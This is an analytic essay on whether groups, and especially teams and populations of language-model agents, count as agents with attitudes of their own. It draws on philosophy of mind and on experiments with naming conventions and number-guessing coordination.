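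Whether two agents with the same goal form a collective agent depends on how each takes account of the other. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract example that one can picture as two agents choosing a file format. Each scores 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both are using the old format, neither can improve the score by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new format, so the pair is not a single agent when each treats the other's choice as fixed. But if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both pick the new format, and a model with one agent is correct.

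### Five countries treated as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes, and the votes settle where no one could do better by changing only her own vote. The researchers then changed individual preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels from a model that treats each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in citizens into changes in countries, and tested it on 500 other sets.

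They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any preferences changed, or their average under the random dictator. Errors are mean absolute errors summed over the five countries.

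| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The baseline is easy to beat under the first two rules, because it assumes that changing people's preferences has no effect. The result for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting was also certain in advance, apart from errors in learning. This rule adds up the citizens' preferences, and the sum has the same mathematical form that the researchers assumed for countries. Median voting is the better test, because nothing guaranteed that a country choosing its middle vote would behave like an agent of that form. But the researchers did not compare their model with one that predicts pollution directly from the changes in preferences, without treating anything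 as an agent, and such a model might have done as well.

The failure under a random dictator is weaker evidence about agency than it may seem. Pollution levels depend on who is drawn, and neither the model nor the baseline had that information. After the draw, each simulated country acts exactly like an agent with the dictator's preferences. This is the redundant kind of agency that Pettit found in Hobbes's single representative. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, the country's preferences are also redundant, since they are the sum of the citizens' preferences. Under median voting, the researchers needed a neural network with four hidden layers for the translation, and few people would say that such a network expresses the country's preferences "readily" in terms of citizens.

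### What full access to the parts leaves standing

Jørgensen and colleagues give three possible reasons for using a model with collective agents:

- The detailed system may be a black box in which nobody can simulate a new intervention.
- Working out what all the individuals will do may take too much computing.
- The higher-level model may help to answer abstract questions, such as how country A would react if country B adopted a certain policy.

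With full access to its parts, the system is no longer a black box, provided that access includes the ability to rerun it and not just a complete log. The computation required is still an obstacle, though a smaller one as computers improve. It affects whether anyone can *readily* restate a claim about the group, and therefore whether realism is redundant, but not whether the group has attitudes.

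The abstract questions are harder to dismiss. To predict from the detailed model how country A would react to B's new policy, one must first specify which citizens of B changed their minds, and there are many possibilities. If A would react the same way to all of them, the higher-level model captures a fact that no single run of the detailed model does. This is the realization-insensitivity that List and Menzies looked for in a board's decision. The skeptic can still restate this fact as a claim about every combination of citizens that would lead B to adopt the policy, though not always easily. An engineer with access to a team's log and software could test many of the possibilities, but she would be doing so to find out whether the higher-level statement is true.

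### Whether causal powers drain to the lowest level

Philosophers of mind have debated the same objection to Kim's exclusion argument. If neurons leave intentions no causal role, then molecules should leave neurons none, and so on at each lower level. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem may also extend to sociology, economics, geology and biology.

Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks what would follow if physics had no lowest level. Under the exclusion principle, each level would lose its causal powers to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. Block thinks physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level, but that we shouldn't conclude from this that it is unsettled whether anything has a cause. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that the company owes no damages because physics leaves open whether cancer ever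 causes death. Since we should reject the lawyer's argument, Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false.

Kim had already tried to stop the drain in his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*. He pointed out that a person's mental properties and the physical properties on which they depend both belong to the person, so no powers pass from people to their cells. Block calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because a mental property can still lose its powers to a physical property of the same person. But Kim's point matters for groups, because a particular pattern of five votes is a property of the whole board and not of any single director. Even if the pattern excludes the board's decision as a cause, the merger still has a cause that belongs to the board.

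Kim's other reply concerns properties that consist in having certain parts in a certain arrangement. Being water, for example, is being made of H₂O molecules. Because the property is identical with the arrangement, the two do not compete as causes, and the property causes whatever the arrangement causes. Kim even granted that such properties have "novel causal powers" that none of the parts have. On this view, causal power does not drain to a lower level when a property is identical with an arrangement of parts.

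Block doubts that there are enough identities to do this. A diamond and a piece of glass are both rigid, and their rigidity has the same effects on how they turn, but their molecules are arranged quite differently. Rigidity therefore can't be identical with either arrangement. Kim usually said that such cases involve two different properties that share a name. Block thinks Kim still had to justify splitting a property that behaves the same way under the same laws. Kim (2003) answered Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* with a revised version of the argument. He said it was designed to show that, on one popular view of how the mind relates to the physical world, mental properties lack causal powers of their own.

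Kim's identity reply allows that being an actor and a critic connected in this way is a property of the whole robot, with effects that neither part has alone. But an engineer could replace both parts with a program that tries each corridor a hundred times and then takes the better one. The robot would still pursue the reward and change corridors if someone swapped the chargers. Kim would have to say that the two robots have different goal-like properties that happen to produce the same behavior. So the individualist can use Kim's argument without draining all causes away, but only by accepting that wholes are identical to arrangements of their parts. This supports redundant realism, which identifies the group's attitudes with facts about its members, better than eliminativism, which denies that the group has any attitudes.

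### Unity within a person and across people

The philosopher Carol Rovane draws a more radical conclusion than List and Pettit do. In her view, an agent exists wherever a set of thoughts forms the proper basis for deciding what to do, and holding those thoughts together in a consistent view takes effort and will. Thoughts are not unified in this way just because they occur in one brain. People can achieve this unity across a whole human life, across several people who deliberate as one, or within only part of someone's life.

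Rovane thinks that people who form a group agent usually lose some of their own unity. The thoughts they contribute belong to the group's point of view, and each person keeps a smaller point of view made up of their remaining thoughts. Brown, who privately opposes tenure but signs the committee's letter to the dean, would be a simple example. List and Pettit think that human beings remain agents whatever groups they join, and they find the idea of several independent voices in one person almost comic. An intermediate view is that members who set their own interests aside could form a fully unified group and still be agents themselves.

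Rovane's account explains why people behave differently in different roles, but so does the simpler view that Brown is one agent who recognizes the committee's authority. Brown has only one body, so he can't both sign the letter and refuse to sign it, and he will have to answer later for what he does. That gives people a strong reason to unify their thoughts across a whole life, though they may not succeed. A language-model agent has no such body. Engineers decide which memories and messages reach it, and they can give two agents one memory or divide one agent's memory in two. Rovane's claim that unity can have different boundaries is therefore easier to accept for AI systems than for people.

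### How the skeptic can answer

The skeptic can accept the conclusion for AI and say that single AI agents don't have attitudes either. Then neither the team nor any of its agents wanted anything. This position is consistent, and an investigator can still describe the system by its inputs, outputs and recorded text. But it gives up methodological individualism for AI systems, since explanations can no longer rest on individuals' attitudes. It also gives no reason to describe the system agent by agent rather than in larger or smaller pieces.

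The skeptic has to name a special level to keep the conclusion from applying to people, and could choose the level where consciousness is found. If only a conscious being can believe anything, then people have beliefs and a company has none, however well its procedures work. Functionalists like List and Pettit reject that premise. Even if the premise is right, it doesn't help identify the individuals in an AI system, because nobody has established that any part of one is conscious.

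The skeptic could also answer with Moen's point that committee members, unlike neurons, may adjust what they contribute to change the group's conclusion. The critic is like a neuron because it doesn't distort its predictions to steer the actor. The skeptic could therefore count the robot as an agent and deny that a committee of strategic voters is one. This seems the best of the skeptic's answers, because it points to a real difference between groups and most of their members. But a skeptic who gives it must accept that a group of sincere members could be an agent, and it would take experiments to find out whether a given team of AI agents is such a group.

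### What counts as one individual in AI

A skeptic who wants to stop at individuals in an AI system still has to say which things they are. For a team of ten agents that all run on one model, there are at least four candidates:

| Candidate | Number in the team | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One | Can't explain why two agents disagree |
| The running instance, a loop with its own instructions and memory | Ten | Engineers can copy, merge or erase the memory |
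| The persona, a character presented in the text | One, ten or many more | One instance can produce several, and several instances can share one |
| The single computation, one call to the model | As many as there are calls | Retains nothing for the next call |

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, explain why none of these is as clear a unit as a human being. They say that to identify something as an agent, one must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through time, recognize it on another occasion and describe it without contradiction. A language model makes all of this difficult. It keeps no record between calls unless someone supplies it, it can answer the same question differently, and small changes in wording can change what it does. Several agents can also run on the same model, which makes them hard to tell apart from the model or from each other.

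Their argument counts most strongly against treating a single computation as the agent, because the computation ends before any plan can be carried out. They also hold that recognizable agency appears only in larger patterns of behavior, not in a network's internal activity. The weights last longer than a single computation, but they are the same for all ten agents, so they can't explain why one agent sent a message and another ignored it.

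The running instance is a better candidate for an individual, because it receives messages, keeps a memory and acts. But its unity comes from the software around the model, which controls what the memory contains and when the loop ends. Perrier and Bennett observe that a human being's identity rests on a body and a unified mind, while a corporation's rests on stable institutions such as the law. A running instance is more like the corporation. A skeptic who accepts it as an individual therefore accepts that organization can make many computations into one thing, and can no longer dismiss a team merely because only organization holds it together.

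Personas raise a further problem, because one instance may contain several. Junsol Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, and used another language model to judge the written reasoning. Question-and-answer passages were much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same origin, even after the researchers allowed for length. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five distinct perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a skeptical one that rechecked earlier assumptions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's.

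To test whether this style of reasoning matters, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it fell to 23.8% when they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction. Strengthening the pattern also produced more questions, disagreements and changes of perspective. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. By the 120th training step, the judge found two personas in its reasoning, which referred to themselves as "we".

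These results show that a conversational style can help a model reason, but not that there are several reasoners. The stronger pattern also made the model check its results far more often, which a single reasoner can do. The judge may find speakers where there are none. The researchers validated it on transcripts of human debates, where it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Those debates had separate speakers, so the test can't show whether a model's reasoning has them too. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

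One reason to prefer the second description is that the voices in a model's reasoning all come from the same weights and draw on the same text, so none of them has information that the others lack, whereas the two tellers at the divided bank each knew something that the other didn't. An investigator could explain most of what the instance does without deciding how many voices there are. But if the skeptic says that the voices are only a way of describing one system, a realist can ask why the ten instances aren't only a way of describing the team. The skeptic can reply that the instances have separate memories and can act separately. That is true of many teams, but it becomes less true as their agents share more memory.

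How many individuals there are also depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose ten instances of one model read a candidate's file and all recommend tenure. Their agreement may be little better evidence about the candidate than a single opinion, because a flaw in the weights would mislead all ten, but they still count as ten votes. If one instance then deletes the file, only its own instructions and memory can explain why it did so and the others did not. An engineer can tell these cases apart by changing the weights, which affects all ten instances, or by changing one instance's memory, which directly affects only that instance.

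We can't determine how many agents there are from a complete log, because it separates agents only where the software does. Engineers usually keep one record for each running instance, which makes the instances look like the natural individuals, but they could sort the same entries by model or by call without losing any information.

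## Populations of language models that agree on a name

Whatever one counts as the individual in an AI system, an engineer can question one instance by itself and then let many copies of it interact. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did both in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Some of their populations reliably favored a name for which single agents had shown no preference.

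### The naming game

Software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The software then drew another pair. The main experiments used 24 agents, all running the same model, and ten single-letter names. An agent's prompt contained the rules and a record of both players' choices and its own points from its last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population, so agents had no incentive to bring about agreement in the whole group. The software also shuffled the list of names for each agent at every turn so that no name could benefit from being listed first.

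The researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama model (2, 3 and 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first partners rarely matched, and several names were about equally common. Then one name spread until every agent used it. This happened within 15 rounds of play across the population for every model except Llama 2, which was slower. Populations of 200 agents also agreed in about as many rounds. Populations that chose among all 26 letters reached agreement too.

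An individualist can readily explain the shared name as a result that nobody planned, like Hayek's path through the wood, but has difficulty explaining which name wins.

### Favorites that no agent has alone

When the list was the whole alphabet, populations settled on A. Single agents with an empty memory already chose A far more often than any other letter, so the members' individual preferences explain the result. With a ten-letter list that left out A, single agents running Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference, but those running Llama 3 and 3.1 did. The researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, for a cleaner comparison.

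| Model | Single agents with empty memory that chose M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the figures for single agents differs significantly from half, although each is based on at least 5,000 choices. A test can still miss a very small preference, and in the standard mathematical model of the naming game, even a small preference leads the whole population to settle on the preferred name. This might explain the result for Llama 3.1, whose single agents leaned very slightly toward M, but it cannot explain why every Llama 3 population chose M when single agents leaned, if anything, toward Q.

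The result for Claude is much weaker. Its populations split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if they had no favorite. Llama 3 populations that chose between F and J split 24 to 16, which chance could easily produce. The effect is therefore well established for some models and some pairs of names, but it is not a general law.

### How a favorite arises from two interactions

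To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responds to different histories. After one match, it kept the same name 99.4% of the time. After one mismatch, it switched to its partner's choice 97.3% of the time. In both cases it was repeating the name its partner had just used. Averaged over the four possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, which is still not significantly different from 50%.

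The bias appeared at the third interaction. The eight likeliest histories at that point form four pairs that are identical except that Q and M change places:

| First two interactions | Repeats partner's latest name when it was M | Repeats partner's latest name when it was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
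| Mismatch, then mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The agent is more likely to repeat M than Q in every row, and the gap is widest when it has failed twice. On average it now chooses M 56.3% of the time. Its partners then encounter M more often, matches on M become more common, and M takes up more of the agents' memories. Anyone who had stopped measuring after the second interaction would have predicted the wrong name, because the agents slightly favored Q at that point.

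So the agents were disposed to favor M in certain situations, which testing them with an empty memory could not reveal. "Collective bias without individual bias" is accurate only if individual bias means the bias of an agent that has not yet interacted with another agent.

### Committed minorities

The researchers also tried to overturn an established name. They filled every agent's memory with one name and then added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to make the rest switch.

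| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Laboratory experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for Llama 3 are not directly comparable with the others, because its populations were twice as large, its agents remembered only three interactions, and the researchers ran each condition three times instead of ten. But within every model except Claude, M was harder to replace than Q. Llama 3.1 populations that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

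### Whether the models already knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the result may be theory leakage, with the models repeating published research on coordination games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what the best move was after a match and how play would converge. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted how play would converge overall. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program makes agents discard other names after a match, which makes later matches on the same name more likely.

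In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that discarding names is a standard part of the naming game and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why one wins. They asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that followed the models' advice and kept the first name that worked would hinder agreement across the population, because different pairs start with different names. They also pointed to the committed minorities, since a model reproducing a known outcome would not have given up an established name.

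The reply is convincing about the bias. Published research may have taught a model that conventions emerge, but not that M should beat Q, or that Llama 3 should favor M more strongly than Claude does. The reply is less convincing about convergence itself, and it acknowledges that the influence of training data is hard to test conclusively. This matters little for the dispute about individualism, because an agent's dispositions can explain what a group does regardless of where those dispositions came from.

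An independent test gave more mixed results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve open-weight models, most of them small. Ten of the models usually reached a convention. At first every agent saw the names in the same order, and agents seemed to agree without negotiating. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still agreed every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Bin Tareaf attributes much of the agreement to the agents starting with the same preference among the names. Where that is right, examining the members alone does explain the outcome, as it did with the letter A. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in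 none when a table gave the same information.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies a related task in which agents choose between two opinions. It uses somewhat newer models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini) in populations of 20 to 500. As populations grew, the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' standing bias toward one opinion tended to shrink.

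### Members alone and members with a history

These results distinguish between two versions of individualism. Isolated individualism explains a group by how each member behaves when examined before interacting with any other. Interactive individualism also includes how each member would respond to any possible history of interaction with the others. The results from the Llama 3 populations count against isolated individualism but fit interactive individualism very well.

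Few individualists in social science held the isolated version. Watkins, for example, included people's relations in a "rock-bottom" explanation. But the isolated version resembles a common practice in AI safety, where researchers have mostly looked for bias in one model talking to one person. The experiment shows that such a test can miss a bias that appears only in a group.

A follow-up study shows how much the interactive version of individualism can explain. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) again used two names and a memory of up to five interactions. Each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, they measured the probability that a model would choose each name. When they replaced the language models with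 these probabilities, the simulated populations behaved much as the real ones had. The measurements require only one agent, because an experimenter can write any history into the prompt.

With this method the team could run each population a thousand times. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favored "gay". Single agents running four different models responded almost identically to "her" and "his", but populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, the same word won whenever the population agreed.

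For very large populations, Flint and colleagues could dispense with simulating the agents one by one. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term on the right counts the agents that leave state k, and the double sum counts those that enter it from every possible kind of meeting. The equation depends only on the dispositions of single agents and the rule that pairs them at random. This supports the skeptic, because the population's bias toward M is real but can be derived from the table and the pairing rule, so positing a real group preference would be redundant here.

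However, Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, remark that such success is to be expected when agents decide only on what they are shown and the measurements record whatever they respond to. It can be hard to know what agents are responding to. In their simulations, an agent decides whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts it follows have shared it. The agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Predictions based on the fraction alone were wrong about how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, while predictions that used both numbers were close.

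Interactive individualists also have to specify who meets whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes Llama populations that failed to agree on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other. On two kinds of network, where agents kept the same few neighbors, some populations did agree. None did when the researchers kept each agent's number of contacts the same but kept changing who those contacts were. The agents' dispositions were the same throughout, so a relation between agents made the difference. Individualists can include such relations in their explanations, as they had to when Hodgson pressed them, but they can't derive them from even a complete table of one agent's responses.

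*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when a population mixes different models, the stronger model's name takes over, because larger models more consistently repeat the majority name in their memory. The paper leaves open whether measuring this consistency outside the population could predict which agents will steer it.

### A preference or a statistical tendency

"The population prefers M" could mean only that populations of this kind usually end up with M, just as a loaded die usually lands on six without preferring it. The best evidence for an actual preference is that Llama 3.1 populations moved from Q to M unaided and held on to M against large minorities. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and the equation above describes the population's return in much the same way, without reference to a goal.

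A better test would be to block the population's usual way of reaching M. An engineer could let the agents send messages and then forbid M for a while. If they recruited newcomers to M afterwards, or gave up points to correct partners who said Q, a preference would predict behavior that the table of responses doesn't cover. She could also award more points for a match on Q and see whether the agents switch once they can discuss it. Refusing to switch for a modest gain would mean they were treating M as worth something in itself, while switching at once would mean they had only been after points. The original agents could do none of this because they could only name a letter, and Flint Ashery and colleagues left unequal rewards to later research. On the present evidence, the populations have only a statistical tendency.

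Agents outside the laboratory also settled on names in June 2026, when thousands of them edited a small public wiki and had to invent usernames. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied 1,201 of these names, which contained 4,128 pieces such as "Agent" or "Scout", only 256 of them distinct. Newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared among the names they could see. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model in which each newcomer copies pieces at random from the last 30 names and invents a new piece 7% of the time. They chose the 7% to match the number of distinct pieces and how often the most common one appeared, so only the rest of the distribution tests the model, but the model fits that well too. They conclude that a population that copies this way has "no opinion of its own" and will follow whoever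 writes first.

If that is right, quite different names might have become popular in a second run of the wiki, whereas Llama 3 settled on M all forty times. A reader could not see that difference from the log of a single run.

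## Ten language models guessing a hidden number without talking

The agents in the naming game could see what their partners had chosen. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents search for a hidden number without seeing each other's guesses or exchanging messages, and tested whether their guesses showed any group-level structure.

In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to the target. The only feedback is whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents aren't told what the others guessed or how many others there are. Riedl took the game from research on human groups, which solve it reliably by taking on different roles.

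If the target is 203 and all ten agents guess 20, their sum of 200 is too low. If they all move up to 21, their sum of 210 is too high. Ten agents that adjust their guesses in the same way can go back and forth forever. They succeed only if some stay while others move, for example if seven guess 20 and three guess 21. Riedl confirmed this with simple programs that always guess the midpoint of the remaining range. Groups of them generally failed unless the target was divisible by the group size.

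In the main experiment, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: each agent receives the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- Persona: each agent also receives a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- Theory of mind: each agent receives a character and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others think.

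### Information that two sources carry only together

A staircase light often has a switch on each floor. Suppose the light is on when exactly one of the two switches is up, a relation logicians call exclusive or.

| Lower switch | Upper switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If all four rows are equally likely, someone who sees only the lower switch learns nothing about the light, because it is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. The same is true of the upper switch. But someone who sees both switches knows whether the light is on.

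Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each switch alone carries 0 bits about the light, but the two together carry 1 bit. That bit is synergy, the information that several parts carry jointly about an outcome and none carries alone.

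Information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either source provides on its own, such as the temperature reading from either of two thermometers in the same room. In the staircase light example, only the synergy is nonzero.

### A score for the whole group

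Riedl's main test, which he calls the practical criterion, compares the group's total with the individual guesses as predictors of the next round:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

Here V_t is the group's error in round t, the sum of the guesses minus the target. X_{k,t} is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target, which is 20.3 when the target is 203. The runs were short, so Riedl recorded each of these quantities only as high or low. A positive S means that the group's present error contains more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information in each is measured separately and added up. A negative S is inconclusive, because the formula can subtract information that all ten agents share up to ten times.

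The score can be positive without any interaction. Suppose two agents who ignore each other each toss a coin to choose 0 or 1, then repeat their number in the next round. The first total fixes the second, so it gives 1.5 bits of information about it, while each agent's own first number gives 0.5 bits about the second total. The score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Riedl therefore compared the real records with shuffled ones. In one control, he cut each run into blocks of two rounds, put the blocks in random order and recomputed the score. He did this 200 times per run and subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one. In another, he shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting difference between agents. Reordering the rounds may not expose agents like the two coin tossers, because it also breaks up each agent's habit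 of repeating itself. Riedl partly addressed this by subtracting each agent's steady trend over time and, in a separate check, what the midpoint-guessing programs would have done. The scores stayed positive overall, though these corrections can't remove every habit an agent might have.

### A clear result for 600 groups but not for one

A run passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05 if shuffled records would score as high less than 5% of the time. Only about 3.5% of the 600 runs passed, although chance alone should produce about 5%. Yet when Riedl pooled the p-values of all the runs, the result was highly significant, with p below 10⁻¹⁶.

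The two results are compatible. The pooled test (Fisher's method) combines the evidence from every run, so a slight lean in hundreds of runs can produce an overwhelming total. More than half of the runs scored above zero after the corrections. But a real lean should also have pushed more than 5% of single runs past the threshold, and it didn't. The test may be too insensitive for runs this short, which would make the single p-values unreliable, along with the pooled test that relies on them. A separate test of whether the scores tend to lie above zero doesn't use those p-values, and it was positive in all three conditions, so the tendency across groups is probably real.

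However, we can learn very little about any particular group from the score. Someone with a complete log of one run could compute the score exactly and still not know whether that group had any structure of its own. They would need many runs under the same conditions, just as they would to find out whether a population of agents has a favorite name.

### Stable groups that succeeded no more often

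Riedl used two other measures. The first, which he calls emergence capacity, tests for synergy between pairs of agents, meaning that their current guesses together predict their next guesses in a way that neither guess does alone. The second measures how well three agents' current guesses predict the whole group's next error. For each measure, he took the median over all the pairs or triples in a group.

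| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triples predict the group's next error | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Only the theory-of-mind groups settled into stable, predictable behavior. But the two measures of synergy gave the clearest results in the plain and persona groups, so synergy by itself is not a sign of coordination.

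The result for pairs also depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the agents' time trends, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not. When he instead subtracted the behavior of the midpoint-guessing programs, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it. He considers the second test stricter because it removes whatever agents would do by following the feedback independently. His argument is reasonable, but the finding is not yet secure because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

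In the stable groups, data on three agents predicted the group's next error no better than data on the best two. Riedl concludes that alignment between pairs of agents supports the stability, rather than anything that requires three or more at once. Since the agents can't see each other, he thinks each one adjusts to the feedback they all receive.

The agents also developed lasting differences, with some regularly guessing higher than others. These differences were more common when agents had personas, and most common when they also had to think about the other agents (the theory-of-mind condition). Which personas a group had made no detectable difference. One agent in a theory-of-mind group picked 8, reasoning that this would cover the lower part of the range if another agent picked 9 or 10.

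However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl also looked for a link between synergy and success using only the first ten rounds of each run, because successful groups stop early and so have less time to develop structure. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did (p = 0.014). This makes sense in the example with the target of 203. The agents must all respond to the same feedback, or their sum will wander, but they must not all respond in the same way, or it will jump between 200 and 210. Riedl also estimated that the theory-of-mind instruction improved performance indirectly by raising synergy, but this estimate just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

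He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The three larger models succeeded in 51% to 75% of runs, depending on the model and the condition, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in at most 14%. Agents running Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck. After being told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they kept returning to the fact that there is no whole number in between, without concluding that the other agents had changed their guesses too.

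### Whether an integrated group is an agent

This experiment gives realists some encouragement. People often say that one team is a real unit and another just a collection of individuals, and Riedl found a measurable difference of this kind between groups that ran on the same model and won equally often. Someone who read one agent's guesses at a time would not see the difference. Because Riedl assigned the instructions at random, he can attribute the difference to them.

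But Riedl computed every score from individual agents' guesses with a short formula, so realism about this structure is redundant. The realist may raise the generalization objection that the same reasoning would count against a person's states of mind, which depend on her neurons in much the same way. This objection defends the reality of the group's structure, but it does not show that the structure adds anything to a full account of the agents.

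The experiment also suits individualist explanation unusually well, because each agent responds only to its instructions, its own earlier guesses and the feedback. An investigator could therefore simulate whole groups from one agent's measured responses, as Flint and colleagues did for names. If the simulated groups became stable under the theory-of-mind instruction and not otherwise, the agents' dispositions and the shared feedback would explain the stability. The midpoint-guessing programs were a crude version of this test, and their failure shows only that the agents were not following the midpoint rule.

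Realists face a further problem, because a system can have synergy without having attitudes. The two switches and the staircase light are a perfect case of synergy, and nobody thinks that they believe or want anything. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into his results, and notes that similar structures arise in very simple systems, including models of contagion.

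Each agent's prompt included an instruction to help the group reach the mystery number. The members' goals therefore explain why a stable group corrects its total after every miss, without assuming that the group itself wants to hit the target. To find a goal that belonged to the group, one would have to look for something the group pursued that was not in its members' instructions.

### Synergy as a condition for emergence

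Researchers often call a system emergent, or more than the sum of its parts, without saying what would count against the claim. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose a common standard, under which a system's behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This differs from Bedau's weak emergence, which the staircase light lacks because anyone can work out its state without a simulation. The paper uses the number experiment as one of its main examples, but it is not independent support because Riedl is an author of both papers.

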